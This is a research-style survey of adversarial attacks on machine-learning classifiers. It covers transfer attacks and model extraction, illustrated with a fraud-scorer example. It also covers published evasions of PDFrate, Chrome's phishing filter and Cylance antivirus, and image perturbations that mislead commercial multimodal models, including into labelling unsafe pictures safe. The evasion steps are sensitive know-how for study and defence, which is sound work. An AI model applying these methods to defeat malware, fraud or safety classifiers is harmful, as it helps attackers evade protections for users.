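The attack relied on exact scores, unlimited attempts and an operator who did not react. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that hiding the scores might make their method infeasible. They chose the 500 files from a collection of 10,980 and excluded the rest mainly because those showed no network activity in the test environment. Their exclusion is probably weak evidence of how hard they would be to disguise.

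### Attacking a substitute

A transfer attack needs no answers from the target, and it can work even if the substitute is quite inaccurate. Suppose a fraudster trains a scorer on other claims and gets the weights 1.2, −0.3, 4 and −1, while the insurer's real weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2. All four of the fraudster's weights are wrong but have the right sign. FGSM uses only the signs, so it makes the same changes as it would with the real weights, and the fraudulent claim passes.

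Larger models rarely match this well, but a partial match can be enough. If the attacker moves an input a short distance ε along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos α

where g is the target's gradient and α is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For a random direction in a 299 by 299 colour photograph, it is typically around 0.002. A substitute with a cosine of only 0.1 would therefore be about 50 times as useful as guessing.

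This formula covers two of the factors that Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) identified in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*: how sensitive the target is to changes in its input, and how closely the two gradients align. They also found that a simpler substitute often works better. A complex model's loss has many small peaks and dips, and an attack can get stuck on one that other models do not share. Attacks that aim for a confident wrong answer also transfer better than those that stop just past the decision boundary.

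Models trained on similar data have similar gradients because they learn many of the same patterns, including accidental ones. Most of the malicious PDFs used to train PDFrate contained no fonts, since malware doesn't need visible text. PDFrate therefore learned to treat a file without fonts as suspicious. In one example, adding pages with 70 font objects helped cut a file's score from 0.998 to 0.43. Another detector that counts fonts and learns from similar files would probably have the same weakness.

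An attack may not transfer between models trained on similar data if the models measure different features. Xu and colleagues found that the variants that had evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 original files, but the variants that had evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. Hidost classifies a file by how its objects are arranged, and changing that arrangement also changes many of the counts and positions that PDFrate uses. The changes that fooled PDFrate had little effect on the arrangement.

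### Independently trained copies

The best substitute for the target is a second model with the same design and training method. Testing attacks developed on this substitute against the target shows how much protection comes from keeping the exact parameters secret when the attacker knows almost everything else.

Mądry and colleagues tried this with their hardened classifier for small photographs, which was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images. Seven steps of PGD computed on the classifier itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack computed on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, a drop about 60% as large. When the substitute had the same design but ordinary training, accuracy was still 86.0%, so an attacker who did not know about the hardening would have achieved almost nothing in this case.

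When models are not hardened, transfer attacks can have success rates much closer to those of direct attacks. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested two families of medical image classifiers. Attacks on convolutional networks, an older design, succeeded about 93 to 94% of the time with full knowledge of the model and 76 to 79% by transfer. For vision transformers, a newer design, the rates were almost 100% with full knowledge and 91 to 93% by transfer.

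### Rebuilding the model from its answers

Once attackers have extracted a model, they can compute attacks on the copy without sending further queries. The insurer's scorer is easy to copy because it has only five unknowns: four weights and a bias. Each score p can be turned back into log-odds with z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives one linear equation:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b = z

Five well-chosen queries are enough. The simplest choice is to set all inputs to 0, then set one input at a time to 1.

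| Amount, years, claims, documents | Score | Log-odds | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.269 | −1 | Bias = −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.731 | 1 | First weight = 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.119 | −2 | Second weight = −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.881 | 2 | Third weight = 2 − (−1) = 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.047 | −3 | Fourth weight = −3 − (−1) = −2 |

Real claims would look less artificial, and almost any five will work if their inputs vary independently. If all five have the same number of documents, for instance, the attacker cannot separate the effect of documents from the bias. The attacker does not need to know how the code scales the inputs, provided it only multiplies them by a constant. If the code divides the amount by €10,000, the equations give a weight of 0.0002 per euro, which is just as useful.

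Now suppose the insurer hides the score and shows only "flagged" or "approved". The attacker can start with the flagged claim from the earlier example, whose log-odds are 0.7, and change one input until the answer switches:

- The amount has to fall by 0.35.
- The number of past claims has to fall by 0.233.
- The number of documents has to rise by 0.35.

An input with a larger weight needs a smaller change, so these distances show that the sizes of the three weights are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 2. Increasing the years as a customer to the maximum is not enough to get this claim approved, so the attacker first lowers the amount to 0.4 and then finds that the years have to rise by 0.3. From the same starting point, the amount alone would have to fall by another 0.15, so its weight is twice that of the years.

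Binary search locates each switch to within about a thousandth of the input's range in ten queries. Because the score is hidden, the whole attack takes about 40 queries instead of five. It cannot reveal the absolute size of the weights, because doubling all the weights and the bias would leave every decision unchanged. The attacker doesn't need it, since the ratios of the weights and one boundary point are enough to predict every decision.

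Large neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters. Even if each answer gave 1,000 useful equations, one for each class score, the attacker would need at least 25,000 answers. The equations are also nonlinear, and rounded scores make them inexact. Different sets of parameters can produce identical answers, for example when two neurons swap places along with their connections.

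Attackers without inside knowledge of a model usually build an approximate copy of it. They send inputs to the target, record its answers and train a new network to give the same ones. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) describes an attacker who has some or all of the target's training data and replaces the original labels with the target's answers. The substitute trained on this data imitates the target's defences as well as its ordinary decisions. The paper tests nine published defences against this kind of attacker and others without inside access to the model. Seven improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

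An attacker can sometimes use an application's documentation instead of querying it. PDFrate's makers had described 135 of its 202 features and kept the other 67 secret. Šrndić and Laskov built a version with only the 135 described features and the same training files, and it classified PDFs almost as well as the original. Xu and colleagues used this version as their target.

### Commercial image and multimodal models

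In December 2017, Ilyas and colleagues made Google's Cloud Vision service give an image a wrong label that they had chosen, in what they described as the first targeted attack on the service. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimated that the attack had taken about 20,000 queries for one image.

Recent attacks on commercial models often need no queries. They mostly target multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures as well as text. The attacker uses public image models such as CLIP, which turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and gives matching pictures and captions similar lists. The attacker changes a picture until its numbers resemble those of a different picture or phrase, and the commercial model then often describes the wrong content.

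In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) deliberately used only ordinary PGD on public CLIP models. They altered eight photographs of historical events to match the phrase "fake news" and asked commercial models whether the pictures were real. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate method on three CLIP models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) also used a public multimodal model to find out which parts of a picture mattered most.

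| Test, without queries to the target | Largest change per colour value | What counts as success | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8/255 | The model calls a real photograph fake | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview 100%, Grok 4.2 97.5%, GPT 5.4 67.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 67.5%, Qwen 3.6 Plus 47.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 37.5% |
| Nie and colleagues | 8/255 | Description resembles the target picture (similarity above 0.5) | Grok 4.3 57%, Gemini 3.1 53%, GPT 5.4 52%, Claude 4.6 40% |
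| Nie and colleagues | 16/255 | Same | Grok 4.3 85.7%, Claude 4.6 81.6%, Gemini 3.1 80.9%, GPT 5.4 77.2% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 16/255 | Same, but similarity of at least 0.3 | GPT-5 93%, Gemini-3.5-Flash 81%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% |

Queries to the target helped only a little in the last test. With 121 queries per image, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%.

Specialised image classifiers were vulnerable too. Zhang and colleagues made 100 altered versions of ten explicit pictures. Two commercial detectors recognised all the originals but classified the altered versions as neutral. Nie and colleagues asked general models whether unsafe pictures were safe. Their attack cut the detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

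Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. An older method called M-Attack, with the same budget of 16/255, succeeded on 96% of images against GPT-5 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, but on only 29.1% against GPT 5.4 in Nie and colleagues' tests. Against the Claude models, it succeeded on 9% in the first set of tests and 42.8% in the second. The two sets of tests used different model versions, images and definitions of success.

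The budget also has a large effect. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini-3-flash, and reports average success rates of 4.0% for changes of up to 4/255, 28.3% for 8/255, 60.0% for 16/255 and 80.0% for 32/255. The higher rates come from changes that an attentive person may notice. Zhang and colleagues report that even changes of 4/255 or 8/255 can be visible in high-resolution pictures.

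Some attacks transfer badly. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) tried to make models uncertain about what to write instead of making them see a particular object. Small changes had no useful effect on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 or Grok 4, which still described the picture correctly. Pictures with prominent text are also difficult to disguise, because the models can read it. For medicine packages, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255. When they altered the photograph in a news article but not the text, the attack failed on every model.

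### What secrecy takes away

Keeping the model file secret stops attackers from computing the gradient on their own computer, which is the easiest method because it involves no charge per query and no risk of being noticed. Other methods remain available, and the effort they take depends on the application. Attacking the insurer's small scorer takes between five and 40 queries, so hiding its file achieves very little. Attackers also succeeded against the commercial image models, whose parameters are secret, by using public models trained on other data.

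Secrecy should help more when nothing similar is publicly available, the application returns only a decision, and each failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker. A bank's fraud detector may meet all three conditions. Even then, the bank has to keep its training data and code secret, as well as the model file.

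## How much knowledge of data, features and code helps the attacker

To measure how much a piece of secret information helps an attacker, researchers have to attack the same application twice with the same method and perturbation budget, giving the attacker the information in only one of the attacks. Few studies do this. Many compare an attacker who knows everything with one who knows almost nothing, which does not show whether the parameters, the training data or the code made the difference. A handful vary one or two items at a time, and their results agree fairly well on how much the parameters help, but much less on how much the training data helps.

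### Features: the attack on PDFrate

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) describes an attack on PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDFs running as a public website. Anyone could upload a file and get back a score, the share of PDFrate's 1,000 decision trees that classified the file as malicious. The researchers took 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should be harder to disguise than files outside that data. All but three had a score of 100%.

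Šrndić and Laskov refined their code for the 135 published features by comparing its results with the details the website showed for test files. They could set 35 of these features to almost any value and increase another 33. They did this by adding text between the table that lists a file's objects and the last few lines of the file. A PDF reader skips this gap, but PDFrate searched the whole file. For instance, adding the text "obj obj" raised PDFrate's count of objects by two without affecting the PDF reader. The attack therefore relied on knowing how the preprocessing worked, as well as which features it measured.

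The study compared four attackers, all of whom knew these features. Some also had PDFrate's training files, and some knew the type and settings of its classifier. Attackers without the training files used a replacement collection of the same size, with malicious files from the scanning service VirusTotal and ordinary PDFs from Google searches.

The imitation attack copied the features of harmless files into each malicious file. It tried 30 harmless files per malicious file and kept the version that scored best on the attacker's own substitute model. The other method, the gradient attack, followed the gradient of a substitute model while staying close to the features of known harmless files.

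| What the attacker knew | Attack | Median PDFrate score |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Imitation | about 42% |
| Features | Gradient | about 33% |
| Features, type of classifier | Imitation | about 37% |
| Features, training files | Gradient | about 29% |
| Features, type of classifier, training files | Imitation | about 28% |

An attacker who knew only the features lowered the median score from almost 100% to 33%. When rows with the same attack are compared, knowing the training files lowered the median by four to nine points, and knowing the type of classifier lowered it by about five. If PDFrate had classified files with scores above 50% as malicious, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in every row except the first.

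Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowledge of the features was the main cause of the insecurity. That is plausible, but they did not test an attacker without this knowledge, because they knew of no method such an attacker could use. The drop to 33% therefore does not measure how much knowing the features helped. Two years later, Xu and colleagues evaded a copy of PDFrate with an evolutionary search, which made random changes and used the detector's scores to guide the search. Hiding the features may not help much if the application gives an exact score to anyone who queries it.

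Hiding some of the features was not enough to protect PDFrate either. The attackers did not know a third of its features and could not directly change another third. Knowing which features matter most was little help in building real files that evade the detector. In a simulated attack, PDFrate's makers had given the six most important features values typical of harmless files, which badly reduced the detector's accuracy, but they had changed the numbers directly. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to build real files this way, using the ten features they had found most important, the attack had little effect. They could modify only five of the ten, and changing one feature often changed others by accident.

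The real training files also let the attacker predict the website's score more accurately. An attacker who knew the type of classifier but used the replacement files expected a median score of about 18%, and the website returned 37%. With the real training files, the attacker expected 29% and got 28%. An attacker who can predict the score this well can test files privately and submit one only when it is ready. If each failed attempt risks alerting the operator, this may help the attacker more than the small drop in score.

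An inaccurate substitute classifier could still help the attacker. The substitute used in the gradient attack with replacement files classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. The resulting files scored only four points higher than those made with the real training data.

PDFrate was an unusually well-documented research system, and its makers did not retrain the version that was attacked. Šrndić and Laskov noted that better-known malware detectors use features that are unknown or much harder to control. The size of the effect could be quite different for those detectors.

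### Believed and actual success

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, separately varied four things: the features the attacker knows, the learning algorithm, the training examples, and how much of the input the attacker can change. In their tests, the attacker trains a substitute model, tests adversarial examples on it, then uses them on the target. This gives two success rates, the one the attacker expects from the substitute and the one achieved on the target.

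The attacks targeted a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.95% accuracy. Each row below comes from 100 attempts to make the network output a particular wrong digit.

| What the attacker lacked | Believed success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of the features (the edge of the image) | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of the features | 86% | 7% |
| One layer of the network | 99% | 10% |
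| Half the neurons in some layers | 82% | 20% |
| 30% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| 20% of the training images, with similar ones added | 90–96% | 18–19% |

The drop in success rate from 80% to 18% probably comes mostly from losing access to the target's parameters, rather than from losing 30% of the training images. The attacker in the top row had the target's actual parameters, while all the others had to train their own network. The study has no row for an attacker with all the training images and the right architecture but a separately trained network, so it does not show how much the missing images mattered by themselves.

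The lower rows are easier to compare with one another. Attackers who had to use a substitute generally succeeded 18 to 20% of the time, and those who also did not know all the features succeeded 3 to 7% of the time. With 100 attempts each, the difference between 3% and 7% could easily be chance. The gap between these rows and the others is more convincing and is consistent with the PDFrate results.

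An attacker who could not see the edge of the image expected to succeed 67 to 86 times out of 100, but failed almost every time. Someone attacking a bank this way would get no warning from their own tests, and could lose an account with each failure. This protection disappears if the attacker can try the inputs on the real application without consequences.

Restricting what the attacker can change worked about as well as hiding features. An attacker who knew the model fully but controlled only 18% of the image succeeded 4% of the time. The success rate rose to 34% with control over 41% of the image and returned to 80% with control over 62%. Operators may find such a limit easier to maintain than a secret, since a leaked file does not undo it.

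The finding that hiding the architecture adds little protection comes from a separate data-poisoning experiment in the same study. The attacker adds slightly altered but correctly labelled images to the training data so that the trained model misclassifies one chosen image. The attack succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge, 65% when the attacker assumed fewer layers than the network had, and 67% when the attacker assumed narrower layers. Suciu and colleagues point out that ready-made architectures are freely available for many tasks, so an attacker can often guess well enough.

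This is less clear for adversarial examples. In the handwriting test, the attacker with the narrower network did about as well as those with the right architecture but incomplete data, but the attacker with one layer too few did only half as well. Suciu and colleagues took this as evidence against earlier claims that the architecture makes no difference.

They also poisoned a detector for malicious Android apps, a linear model with 545,333 features. Full knowledge gave a success rate of 50%.

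| What the attacker knew less about | Actual success |
|---|---|
| Features: only 60% known | 12% |
| Features: only 20% known | 3% |
| Learning algorithm or its settings | 33–35% |
| Training data: only a tenth of it known | 27% |
| Training data: none of it, but similar apps | 21–29% |

Hiding features again had the largest effect, and attackers who lacked them again expected to succeed more than three quarters of the time. Suciu and colleagues called feature secrecy the most promising direction for protecting linear classifiers. Companies that sell malware detectors already use it by combining properties that anyone can read from a program with undisclosed ones, such as the program's reputation.

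These poisoning percentages do not apply to adversarial examples, which have a different goal. The handwriting test did use adversarial examples, but it covered only one older attack and one small network.

### How much training data is enough

Demontis and colleagues had much more success attacking classifiers of the same kind of handwritten digits. They trained each target on 5,900 images of eights and nines and each substitute on 5,900 different ones. The attacker sent no queries and did not know the type of model. Adversarial examples still transferred between many types of classifier, and those from simple substitutes worked about as well when the attacker had only 1,180 images (20%). Demontis and colleagues concluded that an attacker with a small amount of similar data can fool most of these classifiers while knowing almost nothing about the model.

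Demontis and colleagues' results probably differ from those of Suciu and colleagues because the attacks were different. Suciu and colleagues' attack had to produce one particular digit out of ten, and it used a method that normally stops as soon as the substitute gives the wanted label. Demontis and colleagues worked with only two digits and used the whole perturbation budget to maximize confidence in the wrong answer, which helps an attack transfer.

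Simple substitute models need less data because they change less from one training set to another. Demontis and colleagues trained each type of substitute on ten different samples and measured how much its loss varied at the same input. Attacks transferred less well from substitutes whose loss varied more. An attacker with little data can therefore partly compensate by choosing a simpler model.

Adversarial examples made with a substitute model of a different type could fool even random forests, which have no gradient to follow. In one decision tree, a rule classified an image as an eight if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and as a nine otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the answer from nine to eight. Random forests were much harder to fool in a second test, on Android malware, because the attacker changed at most 30 features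 and so rarely affected enough of the trees.

In both tests the attacker knew the features. That is a realistic assumption for handwritten digits, where the features are just the pixels, but a generous one for malware. Demontis and colleagues' results are good evidence that an attacker can use similar data in place of the training data, but the tests did not cover whether an attacker can replace an unknown list of features.

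Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about how much the training data helps an attacker. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* attacked Bayesian neural networks, which also estimate how uncertain their predictions are, using data with 11 features. An attacker with the training data but not the architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. With a third of the data, the attack weakened less than the researchers had expected.

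In the same study, the attacker's success depended on which features leaked. An attacker who knew only the seven most predictive features did even better than the fully informed one, while one who knew only the seven least predictive did much worse. An operator who can keep only some features secret should presumably protect the most predictive ones, provided the attacker cannot guess them.

*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) studied detectors that look for malicious messages on a car's internal network. Knowing the exact model helped the attacker far more than knowing its training data. Results with the training data were closer to those with no information at all. CANdito, the best detector in the study, was also the worst one for developing attacks. When the attacker knew the training data, attacks developed on CANdito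 made detection slightly more likely on average.

One possible explanation for these results is that attacks transfer better the more closely a newly trained model resembles the target. Two models with the same 11 inputs and the same training data have little room to differ. The car detectors include neural networks that process sequences of messages, and two of those may learn quite different things from the same traffic. Neither study tested this explanation directly, so an operator would have to train a second model on the same data and measure how well attacks transfer.

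### Training data combined with queries

Mahmood and colleagues gave attackers 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images from two datasets, one of 50,000 colour photographs and one of 60,000 pictures of clothing. All the attackers could also have the target label these images and any extra ones they generated, so even 1% of the data helped a lot.

This study's main measure is how much better a defended network did than an undefended one against the same attacker, which makes it hard to tell how much the data helped the attacker. On the colour photographs, a defence based on JPEG compression gained 13.8 percentage points against the attacker with all the images, but gained nothing or did slightly worse than no defence against attackers with fewer images. The undefended network probably did worse against the best-informed attacker, which would make the defence look better by comparison,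 so the result does not mean that extra data weakened the attacker.

Mahmood and colleagues also tested an attacker who had all the training images but could not send queries. Largely the same defences worked best against this attacker as against the one who had the images and could also send queries. The two defences that helped most on the colour photographs can reject an input as suspicious instead of labelling it, and an attacker cannot use a rejected image to train a substitute model.

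One of the two, Buffer Zones, also uses secret preprocessing. Several classifiers each transform the image in a different secret way, and the defence accepts a label only if they agree. In one attack, where the attacker had all the training images and could query the model for labels, the largest version gained 66.7 points on the colour photographs, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 17 points. Because the defence combines secret transformations with voting and rejection, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from secrecy.

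### Comparing attacks from different papers

In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) collected 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers, all from 2022 or later, and selected 20 for closer study. They sorted the attacks by what each attacker knew about the model, the data, the training process and any defence, and compared the reported success rates.

The table gives average success rates against undefended models. ImageNet is the large photograph collection mentioned earlier, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. "Training code" here means the training method and its settings, though the 93% success rate on CIFAR-10 required knowledge of only the loss function and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters).

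| What the attacker had | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 97–100% | almost 100% |
| Scores from queries | 98.5% | 100% |
| Labels from queries | 99.5% | – |
| Training data and training code | 72–93% | 93% |
| Unrelated data and training code | – | 47% |

Parameters or queries alone seem to be enough for an attack, and training data and code are nearly enough, but success falls by half without suitable data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that training data and code add almost nothing for an attacker who has the parameters, but are crucial for one who relies on transfer. They also criticise papers on transfer for assuming that the attacker has the training code without listing it as a requirement.

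The individual numbers are weak evidence, though, because the papers differ in much more than the attacker's knowledge. The 47% comes from one attack on one custom model, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat it as unreliable. The 93% is an average over five common models for a different attack. Unrelated data may well be the main reason for the gap, but a weaker attack or a more robust model could also explain part of it.

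An attack's success can depend as much on the target model as on what the attacker knows. One of the transfer attacks in the ImageNet column succeeded on 89.6% of images against one network and 45.4% against another, although the attacker had the same information in both cases. The method also matters, as two attacks on the same defended CIFAR-10 model had success rates of 21% and 47% even though the attacker had the model's parameters in both.

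The attacks' budgets, meaning how much they may change the input, do not match either. One ImageNet attack could change each colour value by about 10/256, another could completely replace 1,024 pixels, and a third paper did not state its budget. A success rate of 99% with one kind of change and 93% with another does not show that the first attacker's knowledge was more valuable.

Success rates also include mistakes that the model would have made anyway. The ImageNet models misclassified about 25% of unaltered images. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore calculate a score that allows for this, by squaring both rates and subtracting:

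score = (success rate)² − (error rate on unaltered images)²

The best transfer attack scores 0.935² − 0.251² ≈ 0.81, compared with about 0.88 to 0.92 for attacks with access to the model's parameters. The score corrects for a poor target model but not for a different budget.

Such comparisons can be misleading, as the results for defended CIFAR-10 models show. One transfer attack averages 42.5% across five such models, almost the same as the 42% of two of the best attacks with full access to the parameters. This is more likely because the papers tested different defences than because knowing the parameters gives an attacker no advantage. The transfer attack reached only 21.6% against the one model in its test that used Mądry and colleagues' method of training on adversarial examples, and that model already misclassified nearly 13% of unaltered images.

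Mądry and colleagues' own experiment, which used a single target and a single attack, is better evidence on this point. An attack computed on an independently trained copy of their hardened classifier did more than half as much damage as the same attack computed on the classifier itself. Having the parameters made the attack more effective, but it also worked without them.

### Why training data can be crucial or almost useless

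How much training data helps an attacker depends on what other access the attacker has, which explains the conflict over its value. The attacker needs to know which changes to an input push the target model towards the wrong answer. They can calculate this exactly from the model's parameters or estimate it well by querying the model, and in either case they gain little from the training data. Without parameters or query access, the attacker has to train a substitute model, whose quality depends largely on the data and the training code.

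The formula from Demontis and colleagues gives an estimate of the difference. A small change along the substitute's gradient raises the target's loss only cos α times as much as an equally large change along the target's own gradient, where α is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker using the substitute therefore needs a change about 1/cos α times as large to do the same damage.

The insurer's fraud scorer has the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, and the fraudster's substitute has 1.2, −0.3, 4 and −1. The cosine between the two sets is about 0.91. With the real weights, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary is 0.165. A change chosen with the substitute's weights must be 0.165 / 0.91, or about 0.18. Stealing the real weights would therefore reduce the change this fraudster needs by about 9%, and stealing the insurer's old claims as well would not reduce it further.

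If the fraudster has no similar claims to learn from and the substitute's cosine is only 0.1, the change would have to be 1.65. That is impossible because the four inputs can't move that far without leaving the range from 0 to 1. Stolen claims could make the attack easy if they improved the substitute enough, but they wouldn't help a fraudster who already has the weights.

A good substitute model shows the fraudster which way to change the claim, but the model's threshold may differ slightly from the insurer's, so the fraudster does not know when to stop. A single query to the insurer can settle this. Without one, the sensible choice is to change the claim by more than seems necessary, which may make it look odd to a human.

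How much an operator gains by keeping one thing secret therefore depends on what else is secret or restricted. Hiding the training data does little to protect the application's decisions if anyone can send unlimited queries or if the model file has already leaked. It helps most when the parameters are secret, the operator limits queries and no similar data is public. The data may still need protection for other reasons, such as privacy.

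An attacker who has the model's parameters may still want some data. Both attacks on PDFrate used harmless files as a guide to what a normal document looks like, but such files don't have to come from the operator.

### Which assets help most

The ranking below is for an attacker who starts with none of the other assets. It combines the results above with the earlier findings that preprocessing code connects the model's inputs to real files and that knowing about a defence can greatly improve an attack. No study in this section compared otherwise identical attackers with and without an application's complete source code. The table therefore lists the parts of the code separately, and the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

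| Asset | Benefit to the attacker | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and model structure | Very large. Attacks on undefended image models almost always succeed, without queries. | Strong. Many attacks and models agree. |
| Unlimited answers to queries | Almost as large, but queries cost money and may expose the attacker. | Strong for undefended image models. |
| Features and preprocessing code | Large for files and malware. Knowing the features adds little for images, where they are usually the pixels. | Moderate. Two studies point the same way, but the PDFrate test had no attacker without feature knowledge. |
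| Details of the defence | Large for JPEG compression, smaller for a detector of adversarial inputs. | Moderate. The comparisons were direct but covered few defences. |
| Training data | Large if the attacker has no parameters, queries or similar data. Otherwise small. | Moderate. The mechanism is clear, but the measured effect varies widely. |
| Training code | Helps the attacker build a closer substitute. Adds almost nothing to the parameters. | Weak. No study here varied it alone. |
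| Architecture or type of model alone | Usually small, because attackers can guess it or use another type. | Mixed. It mattered little for poisoning and PDFrate, but one handwriting test suggests a larger effect. |

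## Attacks on applications in use

Researchers have defeated several AI applications that millions of people were using at the time. These cases show how attackers obtain features, parameters and code in practice. Researchers carried out and disclosed every attack on a named product described below. There is much less evidence about criminals, and it suggests that they use simpler methods.

### Google's phishing filter in Chrome

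A phishing page imitates a real one, such as a bank's login page, to steal passwords. In 2015, Chrome first looked up each page's address in two lists of known dangerous sites. If the address was on neither, a classifier inside the browser gave the page a score from 0 to 1. Pages scoring below 0.5 loaded normally. For the rest, the browser queried Google's servers, which could examine the page more closely before determining whether to block it. A phisher who got a page's score below 0.5 therefore also avoided the servers' check.

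Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, took this filter apart. It was a logistic regression, like the insurer's fraud scorer, but with 2,130 rules. It computed the log-odds as

w₁ + Σ wᵢ · vᵢ,₁ · vᵢ,₂ · …

where the sum runs over rules 2 to 2,130. Each of these rules has a weight wᵢ and between one and four features, whose values v lie between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the values, a rule counts only if the page has all of its features. The model used 1,009 features in total, covering the page's address, its links and forms, and its words.

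Every copy of Chrome had to contain the model, so Google stored the features as hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into it. The browser hashed the properties of each page and compared the results with the stored codes, so it never needed the original texts. The researchers recovered most of them anyway:

1. They read the source code of Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, and used a debugger to find the function that computes the score.
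2. They read the weights and the hashed features from the browser's memory. The weights were not hashed.
3. They worked out from the code how the browser writes a feature as text before hashing it. A domain name, for instance, follows the prefix "UrlDomain=". This step gave them 14 features directly.
4. For the other 995, they hashed large numbers of guesses and looked for matches.

The guesses came from ordinary data. Trying a list of about 8,000 top-level domains (the endings of web addresses) revealed 69 features in five minutes on a desktop computer. Trying a database of more than two million web addresses took about 20 minutes. For the words, collections of text in seven languages revealed 292 features in just under nine hours. Trying combinations of letters revealed 281 features, many of them the same, in about 16 hours.

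Liang and colleagues recovered 815 features (80.8%) without needing Google's training data. This gave them 1,807 complete rules (84.8%) and parts of another 196, while 127 rules remained entirely secret. Hashing did not protect the model because phishing pages contain ordinary words and addresses, which anyone can collect and try.

They then took the 100 most recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public collection, and tried two ways of disguising them. The first was to add features with negative weights. Added words could match the background colour so that visitors would not see them. On average, adding 2.2 links or forms, or 3.7 terms, was enough. The second was to remove features with positive weights, for example by changing a word from singular to plural. This never took more than five changes.

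Adding six terms to a page that imitated Chase Bank's login page cut its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784, an average drop of about 1.25 in log-odds per term. With either method, all 100 pages loaded in Chrome without a warning.

Liang and colleagues report no fix or other response from Google. Four years later, *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2020) still described a filter with 2,130 rules and a threshold of 0.5, although Google was by then retraining the weights every day.

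### The same filter with less knowledge

Lei and colleagues tested three attackers against this filter. One knew the rules and their weights, one knew only the rules, and one knew neither but could see each page's score. None knew the training data. All three succeeded on every page, taking less than a second per page on average. The disguised pages looked and worked as before.

Knowing the rules may still have helped, but a success rate of 100% leaves no room for improvement. The number of attempts would have been a more sensitive measure. The third attacker also had an advantage that outsiders often lack, because the filter ran on the attacker's own computer and gave an exact score for every attempt. The researchers could not run the attack on any of the eight other phishing detectors they looked at, because each was either inaccessible or returned no score.

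They could still test finished pages on one of the eight, Bitdefender TrafficLight, although its maker has published nothing about how it works. Up to 81.25% of the pages evaded it. Many phishing detectors rely on similar properties of a page, so a page altered to evade a detector that attackers can inspect may also evade one they cannot.

### Cylance's antivirus product

CylancePROTECT used a neural network to decide whether a program file was malicious. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to bypass it by studying a copy of the product.

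The product's detailed log file recorded a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. Cylance had obfuscated the code (made it deliberately hard to read), but the researchers could still follow it with help from patents and public talks. The model file was encrypted, with the key inside the product. At first the researchers did not need the key, because they could write a small program that called the product's own scoring function and use it to test as many files as they liked in private.

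The code turned each file into about 7,000 features. The network converted these into 256 numbers, then into another 256, and finally into one score. A second mechanism then compared the file with a few dozen stored exceptions and could overrule the network. Imitating an exception looked hopeless because a file would have had to match it on thousands of features.

However, many of the features depended only on which text the file contained, and text is easy to add. The researchers did not know which text to use until they noticed the name of a popular online game among the exceptions. They guessed that Cylance had once wrongly blocked the game and then retrained the model to accept it, which might have made the model favour any file with the same text.

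Researchers copied text from a game's program file and added it to the end of a malicious file, where it did not affect how the program ran. This raised the model's score for a modified version of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, from −852 to 999. The researchers reduced the added text from about 5 MB to 60 KB by keeping only what the model recognised. The added text disguised all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and 88.54% of a larger set of 384.

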